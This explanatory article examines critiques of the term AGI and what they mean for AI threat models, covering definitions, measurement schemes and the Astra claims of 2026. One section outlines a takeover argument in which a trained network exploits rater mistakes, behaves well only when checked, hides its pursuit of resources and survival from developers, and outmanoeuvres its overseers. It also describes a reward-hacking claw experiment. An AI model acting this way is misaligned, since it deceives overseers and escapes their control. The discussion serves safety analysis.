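# Arguments that AGI is incoherent or unreachable, and what they mean for AI threat models

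## What AGI means and how threat models use it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term that most often means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which handles one task or one family of tasks, such as chess or face recognition. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal, and Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, believes his company has reached it. Many researchers reject the term because they find no clear meaning in it, think no system could fit it, or regard it as a slogan. Yet writers who warn that AI could escape human control or cause some other catastrophe very often describe the danger in terms of AGI. If the critics are right about the term, these warnings might be unsound, or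 they might only need to be restated with a better one.

### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud used it for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They need not be conscious or work as brains do. Gubrud feared that such systems would lead to an arms race, even if they had no goals of their own. People tire, make mistakes and resist orders, which slows a military build-up. A state whose factories and forces ran without people could expand both very quickly, and its rivals would feel pressure to start first.

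The phrase became popular through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who described its origin in a blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, and they needed a good title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book appeared in the mid-2000s, and Goertzel kept using the phrase. Some years later, someone pointed out to him that Gubrud had used it first. The rival term at the time was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it partly because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given it a different meaning, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel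 also acknowledged flaws in the new name. "Intelligence" was poorly defined, and "general" was a problem because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

The term "AGI" was also a criticism of the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls that computer scientists in the late 1990s were proud of machines like Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some of their colleagues, she says, thought the field had lost sight of its original aim of building a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers the term less fondly, as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing serious work from those wasting their time on games.

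The meaning of AGI has since changed in two ways. Mitchell points out that definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with doorknobs and laundry. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The expected level of skill also rose. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), describes how the idea of generality has merged with that of superhuman ability, although the two are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and Musser counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate.

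### How the definitions differ

The most convenient way to sort definitions of AGI comes from *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), written by four critics of the concept, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. The paper places each definition on two axes. The first is whether a system can *do* tasks straight away or can *learn* to do them. The second is the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

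Most of the well-known definitions concern doing. At the widest scope stands the "universal intelligence" of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, where the range takes in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, keeps to the human range: AGI should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The narrowest scope belongs to OpenAI, whose charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The company has not always kept to this. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has "generally smarter than humans" instead, with no mention of work.)

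The usual example of a learning-based definition is François Chollet's from 2019, which treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Fletcher and Khan (2026) explain in *Pathways to AGI* that Chollet prefers this definition because a developer can achieve high performance on a known task with enough data or narrow tuning, so a high score may be little evidence of how a system would handle a new task. Goldfeder and colleagues also favour learning, but they drop the word "general" and propose a wider goal. They want a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks beyond human reach.

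Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on whether generality means the tasks it performs or the tasks it can learn. A system that did nearly every existing job better than a professional, but could not learn a trade invented next year, would satisfy OpenAI's charter for now and do poorly by Chollet's measure. A system that could learn any trade in a week, but had not yet been taught one, would do well by Chollet's measure and fail to satisfy the charter. The word "generality" is therefore ambiguous in an argument unless it is qualified. It can refer to the tasks a system performs, the tasks it can learn, or all possible tasks, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

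Definitions of AGI also differ on whom the machine has to match. Fletcher and Khan list the best human at each task, a random person, an average, and sometimes the whole of humanity. Anthony Aguirre's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), a chapter of an essay from the Future of Life Institute, argues that "human level" has no single value, because people differ enormously and because a machine will be far above them in some abilities while still below them in others. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs at or above top expert level in essentially all human cognitive tasks and can also acquire new skills. No individual person meets that standard. Superintelligence goes further and means a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) described it as an intellect "much smarter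 than the best human brains in practically every field", and left open whether it would run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is an explicit account of how the properties of an AI system and its setting could cause a specific harm. Developers use threat models to decide which abilities to test for. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, describes threat modelling as a way to identify the capability thresholds at which a system needs heightened security.

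In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah divides a threat model into a *development model*, which explains how people come to build AGI, and a *risk model*, which explains how AGI then leads to catastrophe. Shah thinks that writers tend to supply only one of them. The traditional story is about a utility maximiser, a system that picks whichever action scores highest on some fixed measure. It has a clear risk model, because almost any plan goes better with power, resources and continued survival, but it has no development model, so nobody can tell how likely such a system is. Stories that begin from language models have a development model but lack a clear risk model. Shah wants both parts of a threat model to use the same notion of AGI. Otherwise, a writer could combine a plausible origin from one story with a catastrophe from another, even if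 the two stories mean different things by "AGI".

Shah's own example covers both halves. Neural networks trained on many different tasks develop general skills. Then the world changes, such as through a pandemic, and a widely used system adapts to the new conditions. It remains highly effective but no longer does what people want.

A system of that kind is *misaligned*: it pursues something its developers and users did not intend. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, also includes goals that conflict with the intentions of "society more broadly", and treats misalignment as making loss of control more likely. To judge how large the danger is, a threat model also has to distinguish capability from power. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. *Power* is what it can change in the world, given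 its access, permissions and resources. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, illustrates the difference with a single misaligned AI on a lone server, inside an AI company, and throughout a country's military. The threat differs in each case, though the AI's capability is the same.

### A takeover story with the word in it

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives one of the clearest short arguments that AI could take control from people. It defines AGI as AI that uses broadly useful skills, such as planning, memory and reasoning, to match or outperform people at many real-world cognitive tasks, from writing software to running a company. The outline of the argument below notes in brackets what "AGI" contributes at each step.

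> Within years or decades (a date), a company trains an AGI, a neural network that plans and works at least as well as people do (a capability). The network first learns to predict large amounts of data, then human raters reward the outputs they prefer. Raters can only reward what looks good to them, so the AGI (a label; "the network" would do) learns to behave well when they check its work and to exploit their mistakes otherwise. It also acquires goals that correlated with reward in training but apply far beyond it. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the AGI (a label) seeks both, and hides this while its developers are still testing it. Companies and governments then deploy AGIs widely (a label, and the point at which the systems gain power). The AGIs outmanoeuvre the people in charge of them, who cannot regain control (a capability much greater than the one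 the story began with).

The middle of this story requires less generality than the term "AGI" suggests. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment that used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping and earned the reward. So even a narrow system can exploit its raters. To do so only where it will escape notice, a system needs what they call situational awareness, the ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances when it chooses actions. They tested one facet of this by asking a version of GPT-4 two-choice questions about architecture and training, and it got 85% right. That is well above chance, but answering questions about itself is a long way from using the knowledge unprompted to deceive a developer. The end of the story requires more, because to defeat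 organised human opposition a system needs either skill in many domains at once or a great deal of power that people have already handed to it. For this step, it is reasonable to ask which abilities "AGI" refers to.

Writers on AI risk, then, use the word for three different jobs, and other texts show each of them more plainly.

Sometimes "AGI" names a capability that the argument depends on. The arms race Gubrud describes requires machines that can replace people in every phase of production and war, because any phase that still depended on people, who get tired and can be reluctant, would slow the rest.

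The term AGI sometimes marks a date or a trigger. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, reports a common view among experts that machines will start improving themselves at an accelerating rate once they cross "the threshold of AGI". The same passage predicts a messy run of small advances that blurs the line between narrow AI and AGI, which makes it hard to see where the threshold would lie. Companies have also tied promises and money to reaching AGI. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, typically when the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made $100 billion in profits a condition of declaring AGI. Forecasters also attach dates to AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Legg's median estimate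 for its arrival has long been 2028.

Often "AGI" is only a label. Shah's slides include a note that "AGI" there means a powerful AI system and that the level of power is deliberately vague. OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026) mentions working with "other AGI efforts" on safety, meaning rival developers. Much of Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), would also mean the same without the word. The plan describes the risks in terms of AGI, but against misuse it proposes tests for dangerous capabilities, restrictions on access, and monitoring, which a developer can apply to a model whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

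A writer can delete "AGI" without losing anything when it is only a label. If it names a capability, the writer can try a *restatement*, replacing the word with the specific property that the argument uses, as Joe Carlsmith did with "APS systems" (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness). "AGI" is harder to replace when it serves as a trigger, because people must be able to recognise a trigger when it happens.

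### Five critiques that are easy to confuse

Critics of AGI make at least five complaints, often together. They may argue that the term is *ill-defined*, with no agreed or exact meaning; that nothing, human or machine, is general; that nobody can build such a system; that AGI is not a *milestone*, meaning a point in AI development that people can recognise when they reach it and that changes what they should do; or that talk of AGI serves an ideology or sells products.

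The psychologist Alison Gopnik makes two of these complaints in the Scientific American article, where she denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural", and calls AGI a very good marketing slogan. Both may be true, but neither supports the other. A company can oversell a precisely specified product, and a researcher can sincerely pursue something that does not exist. Someone can also doubt that intelligence is general without doubting what machines will be able to do. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialised, but they also ask the field to build systems that learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do. As for milestones, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", while his company kept trying to build it.

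Some of the objections conflict with each other. To prove that AGI is impossible, a critic needs a description exact enough to show that nothing satisfies it, and a critic who argues that the term is meaningless has no such description. Fletcher and Khan similarly observe that people who deny AGI can ever arrive are already assuming that some specific definition is possible. Much of the confusion comes from treating "ill-defined" as a polite form of *incoherent*, which means containing a contradiction, so that nothing could satisfy the description. For example, "a whole number larger than every whole number" is incoherent, and we know there is no such number because the meaning of the phrase is clear. "A big number" is ill-defined, which makes it too vague for anyone to prove that no big numbers exist.

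A careful critic can avoid the conflict by judging each definition separately, arguing that some describe the impossible, that others describe systems we already have, and that enthusiasts shift between them. This position is consistent, but each verdict applies only to the threat models that use that definition. Ngo and colleagues, for example, say in an endnote that by "general" they mean competence across tasks relevant to the real world, and that the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no single learning method does best on every possible problem, rule out anything wider. They already accept that no machine can be good at all possible tasks, so a proof of this would not count against their argument.

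## The claim that AGI is too ill-defined to be a threshold

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when something has crossed it. Critics who call AGI ill-defined conclude that nobody could tell when it had arrived, and that laws, contracts and safety plans should therefore not depend on its arrival. This complaint often combines four separate objections, which have different remedies.

A word is *vague* when it has no exact cutoff. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest, but anyone who needs a cutoff can choose one. A word is *ambiguous* when it has several meanings, as "bank" does, and a speaker can fix that by choosing one. A word is *essentially contested* when people who understand it still disagree about how to apply it because they disagree about what is valuable, as they do with "fair". Setting a cutoff does not end that dispute, since those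 who disagree will object that it is in the wrong place. A description is *incoherent* when it contains a contradiction, and the only remedy is to give it up.

AGI is a vague term. Most definitions require a system to match people at "most" cognitive tasks, and no one can say whether that means 70% of them or 95%. Researchers at Google DeepMind responded in 2023 by replacing the single threshold with a framework called Levels of AGI, which rates the depth of a system's performance separately from the breadth of its abilities. But this creates several vague boundaries instead of one, and two 2026 papers give incompatible accounts of where the framework places current systems. Aguilera Briones, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that it counts frontier language models as "Emerging AGI", its first level. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it treats current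 systems as competent narrow AI and not as AGI at any level.

### What "general" and "human-level" leave open

Ambiguity does more damage than vagueness, because two people can agree on every fact about a system and still give different answers. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, collect eight notions of generality from the literature on machine learning:

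1. The variety of tasks a system can handle.
2. The capacity to be trained for any task, as opposed to the ability to perform many predefined ones.
3. Performance on tasks or data that were absent from training.
4. The variety of data a system takes in and produces, such as text, images and tables.
5. Performance that people find surprising.
6. The variety of goals.
7. The ability to accept problems stated in a general language.
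8. A general internal representation.

In practice, these kinds of generality do not always occur together. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, but its developers trained a separate copy for each game, so the method was more general than any of the players it produced. Surprise depends on what observers expected, so it is not a property of the system. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Paolo and colleagues (2024), who observe that most papers never define generality, even when their argument depends on it.

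"Human-level" is no clearer. Like Aguirre, Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that people differ too much for the phrase to have a fixed comparison group. The phrase also has no fixed task distribution (which tasks count and how often each comes up) or resource budget (how much time, computing power, data and outside help the machine may use).

Majumdar's own definition makes all of these explicit. A task τ comes from a distribution μ, an agent A attempts it within a budget B, and Π(τ, A; B) is the score. The agent's generality is its average score over the distribution:

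G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on office work and 0.2 on household repairs. If nine tasks in ten are office work and the rest are repairs, its average is 0.83. If the proportions are reversed, its average is 0.27. With a pass mark of 0.7, the agent passes in the first case and fails in the second, although nothing about it has changed. Majumdar proves that the result can depend on the distribution of tasks by comparing a distribution that consists of one task the agent does well with another that consists of one task it does badly. On this view, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, if no distribution is specified.

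The theorem is correct but rather weak. Any average depends on what goes into it, and nobody proposes to judge an AI on a single task. The theorem would matter more if the verdict changed between mixes of tasks that people might seriously choose. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can overturn a verdict, but the proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and an agent currently fails on none, tasks that the agent fails must make up more than 5% of the new mix. A tiny change can alter the verdict only for an agent that was already close to the threshold. So "human-level" is an incomplete description, but people can complete it by specifying the mix of tasks.

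### Contested, but not contradictory

Anyone defining AGI has to decide which tasks matter. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, whereas Hassabis includes cognitive tasks whether or not anyone would pay for them. Choosing between these definitions is a value judgment, not an empirical finding. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore compare AGI with privacy and fairness, where many scholars now accept that competing definitions reflect different values. They list the false appearance of agreement about AGI as one of six "traps" for researchers.

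Aguilera Briones borrows the idea of an essentially contested concept from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who used it for terms in politics, art and morality that both describe and praise. "Intelligence" fits several of Gallie's conditions, though Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it fits them all. Even a partial fit supports the prediction that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not, by itself, settle whether they are AGI.

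The comparison with fairness has limits. People keep arguing about what "fair" means because they cannot do without the word, whereas two researchers who disagree about AGI can usually list the tasks they have in mind and carry on. The dispute is harder to settle when a payment, a legal duty or a reputation depends on the definition. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, for example, reportedly defined AGI in terms of $100 billion in profits.

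The charge of incoherence mostly fails. It does hold if AGI must be able to solve any problem, because mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve certain problems. Majumdar adds that narrowing the class of problems to avoid this makes the word "universal" empty. But a machine that matches a well-educated adult or does most paid work involves no contradiction, since people already do both. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote a different charge from Mueller (2024), who calls AGI "a meaningless concept".

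### Two wordings, sixty-nine years apart

A large survey suggests that replacing the word "AGI" with a careful definition would not remove the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The survey received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Its main questions about human-level AI avoided the term AGI and used two other milestones, assigned to respondents at random.

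One group of 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues asked both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

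The averaged forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labor. (Neither year is the median respondent's answer, though writers often call them medians.) The years for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also put full automation later, by more than sixty years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, which forecast a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

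Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. The questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to forecast later dates. Some people may also have associated "occupations", but not "tasks", with physical work, or thought about adoption despite instructions not to.

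The gap is poor evidence that human-level AI is a meaningless idea, because forecasts changed with the way the question was asked even when the definition stayed the same. Among respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence, those who named a year for each probability put a 50% chance at 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it at 34 years. Some of the instability therefore comes from the difficulty of forecasting. The survey does undermine any threat model that uses a date for "AGI" from one of these questions without a check that its argument concerns the same milestone.

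### The September 2026 claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and two executives declared that AGI was here. One was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which made the chips that trained the model (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and in the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents. The other was Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman had agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

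According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which represents researchers in the field, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that others had proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine tries to do the jobs that people do. The society found that none of these tests was generally accepted, and that Astra had no direct results on several of the proposed dimensions.

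The available results support opposite verdicts. Someone who shares Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning would look first at ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where the player must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. On this evidence Astra comes close to qualifying as AGI, although ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. With the standard set-up, the same model scored 62.7%. Majumdar's point about resource budgets therefore matters in practice, because keeping or losing a record of its own reasoning changed Astra's score by 37 percentage points.

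To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores do not establish that Astra is better than people at most jobs, so it does not meet the charter's definition, or at least not yet. Any model without a body fails Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to Huang by citing a list of ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up. They would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

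There was also an economic test. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported economists' view that an approaching AI boom should show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. The market did not seem to react to Huang's announcement. But this test measures what investors expect from AI, which may have little to do with whether Astra meets a definition of AGI.

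It can even be unclear which system is being assessed. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The AGI Society cautions that abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to Astra.

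Aguilera Briones had already run a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on performance and failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or skill acquisition. The result was unclear under economic definitions. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, which limits the weight of these results, but later events fit the prediction that evidence would not end the dispute. The best competition entry of 2025 scored only 24% on an earlier ARC test. A year later Astra had nearly completed a newer one, and people were still arguing over whether AGI had arrived.

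### Clear cases and a measurable definition

Defenders of the term can reply that a vague word can still apply clearly to cases far from the borderline. No single day turns a child into an adult, but a toddler is clearly not an adult and a forty-year-old clearly is. When the law needs a threshold, it uses a birthday, which is arbitrary but workable. Similarly, Deep Blue was not AGI, but a machine that outdid the best specialist at every task, including physical ones, and learned new trades in a day would be AGI on practically any definition. The difficulty of classifying Astra does not by itself make a warning about such a machine incoherent.

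This answers the charge of vagueness well, but not the other charges. Lawmakers who define adulthood only have to choose a point on one scale, age. AI systems vary on many scales, and Astra can be far ahead of people on some while it is behind on others. A threshold also has to work in disputed cases. If people can't all agree that AGI has arrived until machines surpass humans at everything, the agreement will come too late to be much use as a warning.

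A stronger reply is to supply the missing definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. This fills a gap. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that the AI debate had largely ignored the definition of general intelligence that research on human testing already had. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests designed for people to measure ten broad abilities, weight each at 10% of the total, and count a score of 100% as AGI.

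| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

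The definition removes most of the ambiguity. It specifies a comparison group and a set of tasks, and deliberately leaves out physical skills and economic value. Some judgement remains, because people grade the answers by hand and may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that their equal weights are one choice among many and that the total could be misleading. A system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories, which would severely limit it in work that lasts days or weeks. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

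*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much the weighting matters by rescoring the same results with a geometric mean, a kind of average that a single very low score drags down. GPT-4 had full marks in four areas of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, and the paper gives its geometric mean as 6.3. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so the 6.3 must come from replacing the zero with some small number. The choice between 80 and 6.3 depends on whether strength in one area should make up for weakness in another, which no test result can settle. Hendrycks and colleagues have shown that AGI can be measurable, but others don't have to accept their measure as the right one.

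### AGI as a trigger and as a label

Suppose a safety plan requires a developer to add protections once it has built AGI. In September 2026, the plan would have taken effect if AGI were judged by Brockman's opinion, but not if it were judged by a strict reading of OpenAI's charter. The developer would also have a financial and reputational stake in its own judgment. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition decides when regulation applies, and wants any audit of a definition to record who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. A plan can meet much of this objection by naming the test, the pass mark, the technical set-up and an independent judge in advance. People will still disagree about where the line should be, but they will do so before anyone knows which result would benefit them.

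Even a precisely defined trigger can be the wrong one for a threat model. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can create pandemic pathogens, carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, keep themselves running indefinitely, or conduct AI research without people. A model with no long-term memory would fall short of AGI on their definition, however well it could design a virus. A threat model about engineered pandemics should therefore use the ability to engineer one as its trigger.

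The objection that AGI is ill-defined matters little when the term is only a label. Aguilera Briones exempts research on how systems behave and what risks they pose, because it can proceed without the term. For example, researchers can investigate whether a network exploits its human raters' mistakes without deciding whether the network is AGI. Ngo and colleagues base their account of an AI takeover on this kind of exploitation.

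Arguments about AGI go wrong when the meaning of the term changes partway through. Someone might reason that AGI arrived with Astra, that AGI could outmanoeuvre organised human opposition, and that Astra could therefore do so. Each premise might be true in its own sense of "AGI", but the conclusion does not follow. The same mistake can falsely reassure someone who reasons that Astra is AGI, that Astra has not taken over, and that AGI is therefore safe.

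## The claim that no system, human or machine, is general

Some critics object to the word "general" itself, so a better definition of AGI would not satisfy them. On a podcast in late 2025, Yann LeCun said there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. LeCun and three colleagues made the case at greater length in February 2026. They conclude that an AI could match people at everything and still not be general, and that no machine could be general in any stronger sense.

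### Are people general?

The argument that Goldfeder and colleagues make about people has five steps:

1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world.
2. People are therefore good at the tasks that mattered for survival and bad at many others, however long they practise.
3. People struggle to perceive their own blind spots, so their abilities seem wider than they are.
4. An intelligence is general only if it can do well, or learn to do well, far outside such a limited range.
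5. So human intelligence is not general, and "human-level" does not mean "general".

They never state the fourth step outright, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Their evidence for the first two steps begins with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at some things people find hard, such as chess. On their account, walking feels easier than chess because human survival depended on walking but not on chess. They then argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, who are all bad at it. The best programs play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very difficult. LeCun said on the podcast that people are bad at chess because it requires searching a huge tree of possible moves,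 and human memory is too small for that. Other animals also have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation.

The third step is plausible but easy to overstate. People now know how weak they are at chess because they built machines that play it better.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that two defences of human generality are circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it. The first defence is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, handle objects and reason abstractly. The second is that people can train for almost any specialism, from medicine to plumbing.

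That is a fair complaint about some definitions, but the chess example shows only that people are limited in how well they can do one task, not that they can do few tasks. A grandmaster can also cook a meal, comfort a friend and learn to drive, and Deep Blue could do none of these things. If generality means the breadth of tasks that a system can learn to do usefully, people are far more general than any chess program, even one that beats them at chess. Nobody is general in the stricter sense of performing close to the best possible level at every task, but few people ever claimed that anyone was.

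### The no free lunch theorem

To show that machines cannot be general either, Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search algorithms, which try out candidate solutions one after another in the hope of finding a good one. A problem *f* gives every candidate a score. An algorithm *a* tries *m* different candidates and obtains a list of scores, *d*. If the numbers of candidates and possible scores are finite, so is the number of possible problems, and for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂:

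Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

The left side adds up, over every possible problem, the probability that the first algorithm obtains a particular list of scores. The right side does the same for the second algorithm. Since the two sides are equal for every list, the algorithms do equally well on average by any measure based on the scores they find. Averaged over all possible landscapes, someone looking for the highest point therefore does no better by walking uphill than by walking downhill. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse, on average, on the rest.

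In 1996, David Wolpert proved a parallel theorem about learning from examples. Every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases over all possible yes/no problems, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues recount in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023).

Suppose, for example, that there are three inputs, A, B and C, and each is labeled "yes" or "no". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them, and each way is a possible function. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. Whatever the first two labels are, two functions remain, one in which C is "yes" and one in which C is "no", so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

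One learner, the repeater, guesses that C has the same label as B, and another, the reverser, guesses that it has the opposite label.

| Labels of A, B, C | Who guesses C correctly | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | repeater | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| yes, yes, no | reverser | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no, yes | reverser | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no, no | repeater | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes, yes | repeater | 1/8 | 1/12 |
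| no, yes, no | reverser | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no, yes | reverser | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no, no | repeater | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If all eight functions are equally likely, each learner is right half the time. The last column describes a world in which all three labels often agree. The repeater is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and the reverser with probability 1/3. After two "yes" labels, the chance that the third is also "yes" rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

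Other weights would favour the reverser, so no learner is best in every possible world, though one can still be much better than another in the actual world. Wolpert and Macready make much the same point about search algorithms, whose performance depends on how well they are "aligned" with the problems they are likely to be given.

### Why the theorem does not rule out broad competence

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes. The argument depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems are noise.

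Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. Data with a pattern has a short program, while patternless data has none much shorter than the data itself. For a string of bits picked at random, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is at most about one in 500,000. But real datasets can be compressed a great deal.

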